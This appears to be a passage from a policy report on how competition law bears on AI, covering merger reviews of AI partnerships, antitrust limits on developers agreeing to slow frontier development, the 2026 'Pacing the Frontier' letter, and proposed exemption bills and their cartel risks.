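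Private control carries a similar danger, because voters cannot remove the founders who control Google, Meta and xAI. If the government could never overrule them, the founders alone would decide how to use systems that may soon do much of a state's work. Splitting the power to halt a model among federal officials, states and courts would limit both dangers, but it would also make it more likely that someone halts a model without good cause.

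## Competition law, mergers and agreements between developers to slow down

Competition authorities can block a merger, forbid an exclusive contract or punish companies for colluding. They have reviewed most of the large AI partnerships and stopped none. The laws they enforce also limit how developers can cooperate on safety, because an agreement to release models more slowly resembles an agreement to sell less.

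### Mergers, partnerships and hired teams

When two competitors with market shares a and b merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

A merger of two developers with 10% and 6% of the market would add 120 points to the concentration index, enough for American agencies to presume harm in a highly concentrated market. A merger of companies that sell different things adds no points. Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so the Justice Department cannot use this presumption against their deal. It would have to show how Nvidia could use one business to weaken competitors of the other.

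Partnerships can escape merger review because most merger laws apply only if the investor gains some control over the developer. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the widest test, and can review a deal that gives the investor "material influence", the power to shape a company's policy without a majority of the votes.

| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, mid-2024 | No merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
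| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | No new merger; Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but not control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Too small for review under UK thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | European Commission, September 2024 | No decision, for lack of jurisdiction |

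The Inflection decision matters most for future deals. The CMA treated hiring a team and licensing its technology as a merger, so a company cannot avoid British merger review just by not buying the other company itself. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but it was relying on member states' requests to review it. The EU's top court then ruled that states could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves, and the states withdrew their requests.

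Size thresholds can lead regulators to review a deal too early, before the company is large enough to meet them. Anthropic's sales were very small in the year before the CMA reviewed Amazon's investment. By the time Anthropic was large, Amazon already held its stake, and the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud companies and could give investors sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. According to press reports, US agencies also looked into the deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, but they had not sued over any of these deals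 by the end of 2025.

Officials had sounded more alarmed in 2024. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) reports that Sarah Cardell, the head of the CMA, described an "interconnected web" of investments. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Antitrust and AI* (2025) that heavy enforcement is premature and that competition is healthy in models, cloud and chips. Anthropic's rise supports that view of models, but Nvidia's dominance makes it hard to accept for chips.

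Authorities now seem more interested in how large companies use products they already control. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case about Meta's rules for rival chatbots on WhatsApp. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes coordinated action against AI bundling in the United States, the EU and Britain, and reports that the Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years. The FTC's newest AI investigation instead examines unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC could therefore punish a developer for a false safety claim without reducing market concentration.

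### Five remedies and their effects on safety

Limits on exclusive supply address a few companies' control over chips, cloud capacity and access to customers. In September 2025 the judge in the US search monopoly case against Google barred the company from exclusive distribution contracts for several products, including its Gemini app. A developer with several suppliers can more easily resist one that presses for an early release, but it must also protect copies of its model in more data centres. A remedy that went further and forced developers to supply everyone would need an exception for customers they had good reason to consider dangerous.

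Making it easier to switch providers reduces the effect of habit and technical lock-in. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act is due to ban fees for switching cloud providers, and a similar rule for chatbots could let users take their saved conversations to another provider. Customers could then quickly leave a careless developer, but they could also leave a careful one as soon as a rival released a better product, which would add to the pressure on developers to hurry. Transferred conversations would also need protection, since many contain medical or financial details.

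Publicly funded compute lowers the fixed cost of training. A $1 billion public fund could pay for about one frontier training run at 2024 prices, which might add one competitor, or it could give 1,000 outside safety projects $1 million of compute each. Funding the safety projects would do little to reduce concentration but would let more people check the developers' claims.

Support for open-weight models also reduces the fixed cost and protects customers from a supplier that raises prices or withdraws access. Outsiders can study these models without permission, but they can also easily remove the safeguards. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute found open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities in 2025, and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. A government that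 pays for stronger open models may give defenders less time to prepare.

The most drastic remedy is to separate cloud companies from model developers, which would end a cloud company's incentive to favour its own model. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped the proposal four months later. A forced sale could have deprived Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, of an important source of funding. Splitting Google itself would leave its model developer without advertising profits, so the developer would have less to spend on safety and more need to sell products quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that break-ups and compulsory interoperability or data-sharing may have unintended consequences for security.

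### When American law treats a slowdown as collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts apply it in two ways. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without examining their effects. These include price-fixing and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

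The choice between these tests may decide a case about a slowdown. If a court classifies the agreement as a naked limit on output, the developers probably cannot defend it by proving that their models were dangerous. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

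Some lawyers think a slowdown could still be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He says they fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets companies accept a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a larger legitimate project.

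Suppose four developers build a shared test for sabotage by AI agents and agree to release nothing until it is ready in three weeks. They would have a reasonable case because the delay is part of a joint project. If they instead agreed not to train larger models for a year, without working together on anything, the agreement would look much more like a naked limit on competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down instead of stressing common safety protocols.

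The law is most permissive about cooperation on research and testing, which does little to reduce the pressure to release first. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

### What developers can share

Developers have more freedom to exchange technical information about threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement is a useful model for reports of AI incidents, weaknesses and defensive methods. It is less useful for discussing release dates or spending on training, which competitors could use to coordinate their business plans.

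A standards body could also publish a common safety test that any developer may use, while each company decides when to release its models. But large companies may write a standard that only they can afford to meet. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Fear of antitrust law seems to prevent some cooperation that would probably be legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. The International Center for Law & Economics reports a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased systems, where testing could prevent the most harm. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He testified that the members had been cautious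 even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

The legal uncertainty is real, although companies also have a commercial reason to keep secrets from each other and may cite antitrust law because it is a more polite explanation. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. They were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and groups including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) had asked them to cover AI safety.

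A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, has promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. But the letters often take months and do not bind customers or competitors, who can still sue for three times their losses.

### The European test

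Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a broad slowdown could do all four. Developers could defend the agreement only if they met four conditions:

- It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
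- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

A shared safety test could meet these conditions if any developer were free to use it. An agreed delay would have more trouble meeting the indispensability condition, because the Commission could ask why each company did not test for longer on its own. The developers' best answer would be that none of them can wait while its rivals release models, but they would need evidence for this. If all the leading developers had signed, they would also have to explain how much competition remained.

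The EU has already punished competitors for limiting technical progress. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on emissions-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The fines came to about $1 billion. An agreement between AI developers to slow down would delay a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one, but good motives alone do not satisfy Article 101. An exemption passed by Congress would not apply in Europe, so an agreement among developers that sell worldwide needs to be legal in several jurisdictions.

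### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary, so the letter leaves the decision to slow down for later.

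Signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in Willison's later count. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is unusually broad support from people whose shares could lose value in a slowdown. The count doesn't show what most employees think, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ several times as many people as signed.

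The letter raises little legal difficulty because American courts protect joint requests to the government, even when companies hope to gain from them. If Congress then ordered every developer to meet a safety condition before training a larger model, they would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this approach, using domestic regulation to control when models above a given capability appear.

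A six-month slowdown in the United States alone could use up the country's whole lead in AI. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to between four and six months. The risk of losing that lead is presumably why the letter calls for an international effort. Building a way to verify that Chinese developers had also slowed down would probably take much longer than drafting an American rule.

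In September, the main sponsors of three state AI laws called on developers in a letter to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The framework would be an agreement between competitors, and a letter from state legislators cannot exempt it from federal law.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026. The first step is to embed evaluators in each company, which requires no agreement between rivals. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before further development or release. Holland & Knight says Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training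 runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic and non-democratic governments would agree on verified global limits.

Proposals for coordination between developers carry different legal risks. A published standard for alignment tests could qualify as a safety standard, while a shared ceiling on training compute is much closer to a limit on output. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Such a waiver would not necessarily cover a compute ceiling agreed in those conversations.

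Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. They did not all want the same law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already talking to Anthropic and Google about safety and did not need a waiver to do so. Koenig (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

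Competition officials from both parties opposed a special antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Kanter's argument applies better to reports about threats than to an agreement to slow down, which may well be illegal.

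Mark Zuckerberg made a different objection, that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive is much weaker for a model that helps its buyer attack somebody else.

### Exemptions and government-led agreements

The main proposal for an exemption is older than both the letter and Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. It would also let them agree to delay or limit training and release.

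Companies planning a delay would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. Its authors helped write an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral. They are right that guidance alone is too weak, because it does not stop private lawsuits. But the bill has two gaps. Companies could begin a delay as soon as they gave notice, without waiting for approval. The notices would also be secret, so a start-up harmed by an agreement might not learn of it in time to object.

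The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, while negotiations were still under way.

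The Defense Production Act offers an existing legal route to an agreement to slow down. It allows the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Applying it to unreleased AI models would be new, and the administration would have to want a slowdown, which President Trump has said he does not want.

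The White House Accord is government-led but contains no promise to slow down. The president's support does not exempt the signatories' meetings from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved of it.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

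The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would mostly enrich established companies like Anthropic. An invented example shows how that could happen. Two developers equally share a market worth $4 billion a month, and each spends $6 billion on a new model every six months to avoid losing customers to the other. Each takes in $24 billion a year and spends $12 billion on training. If they agree to release one model a year, they keep the same customers and each saves $6 billion a year, but customers wait twice as long for a better model.

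The plan fails if a third developer refuses to join, because that developer gains six months to overtake the two leaders. The leaders would therefore want rules that also bind outsiders, which is why Ferguson is suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Amodei's essay does say that the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones. There is a good safety reason to bind outsiders, since one careless developer could defeat the purpose of a slowdown, but doing so would also make the agreement profitable as a cartel.

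Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere would lose customers under a rule that burdened it more than the leading developers.

A pause at the frontier can help companies that are behind. If the leaders stop at an agreed level of capability for a year, a developer six months behind can reach that level halfway through the pause. The market would become less concentrated, provided the rules let followers catch up and forbid leaders from secretly improving their models. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would also exempt many start-ups.

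A required certificate could cancel this benefit if it took a follower a year of work to get one or if the leaders controlled who received one. An agreement is easier to defend if it leaves every company free to set its own prices, admits new developers on the same terms and ends on a fixed date unless an independent body finds that the danger remains.
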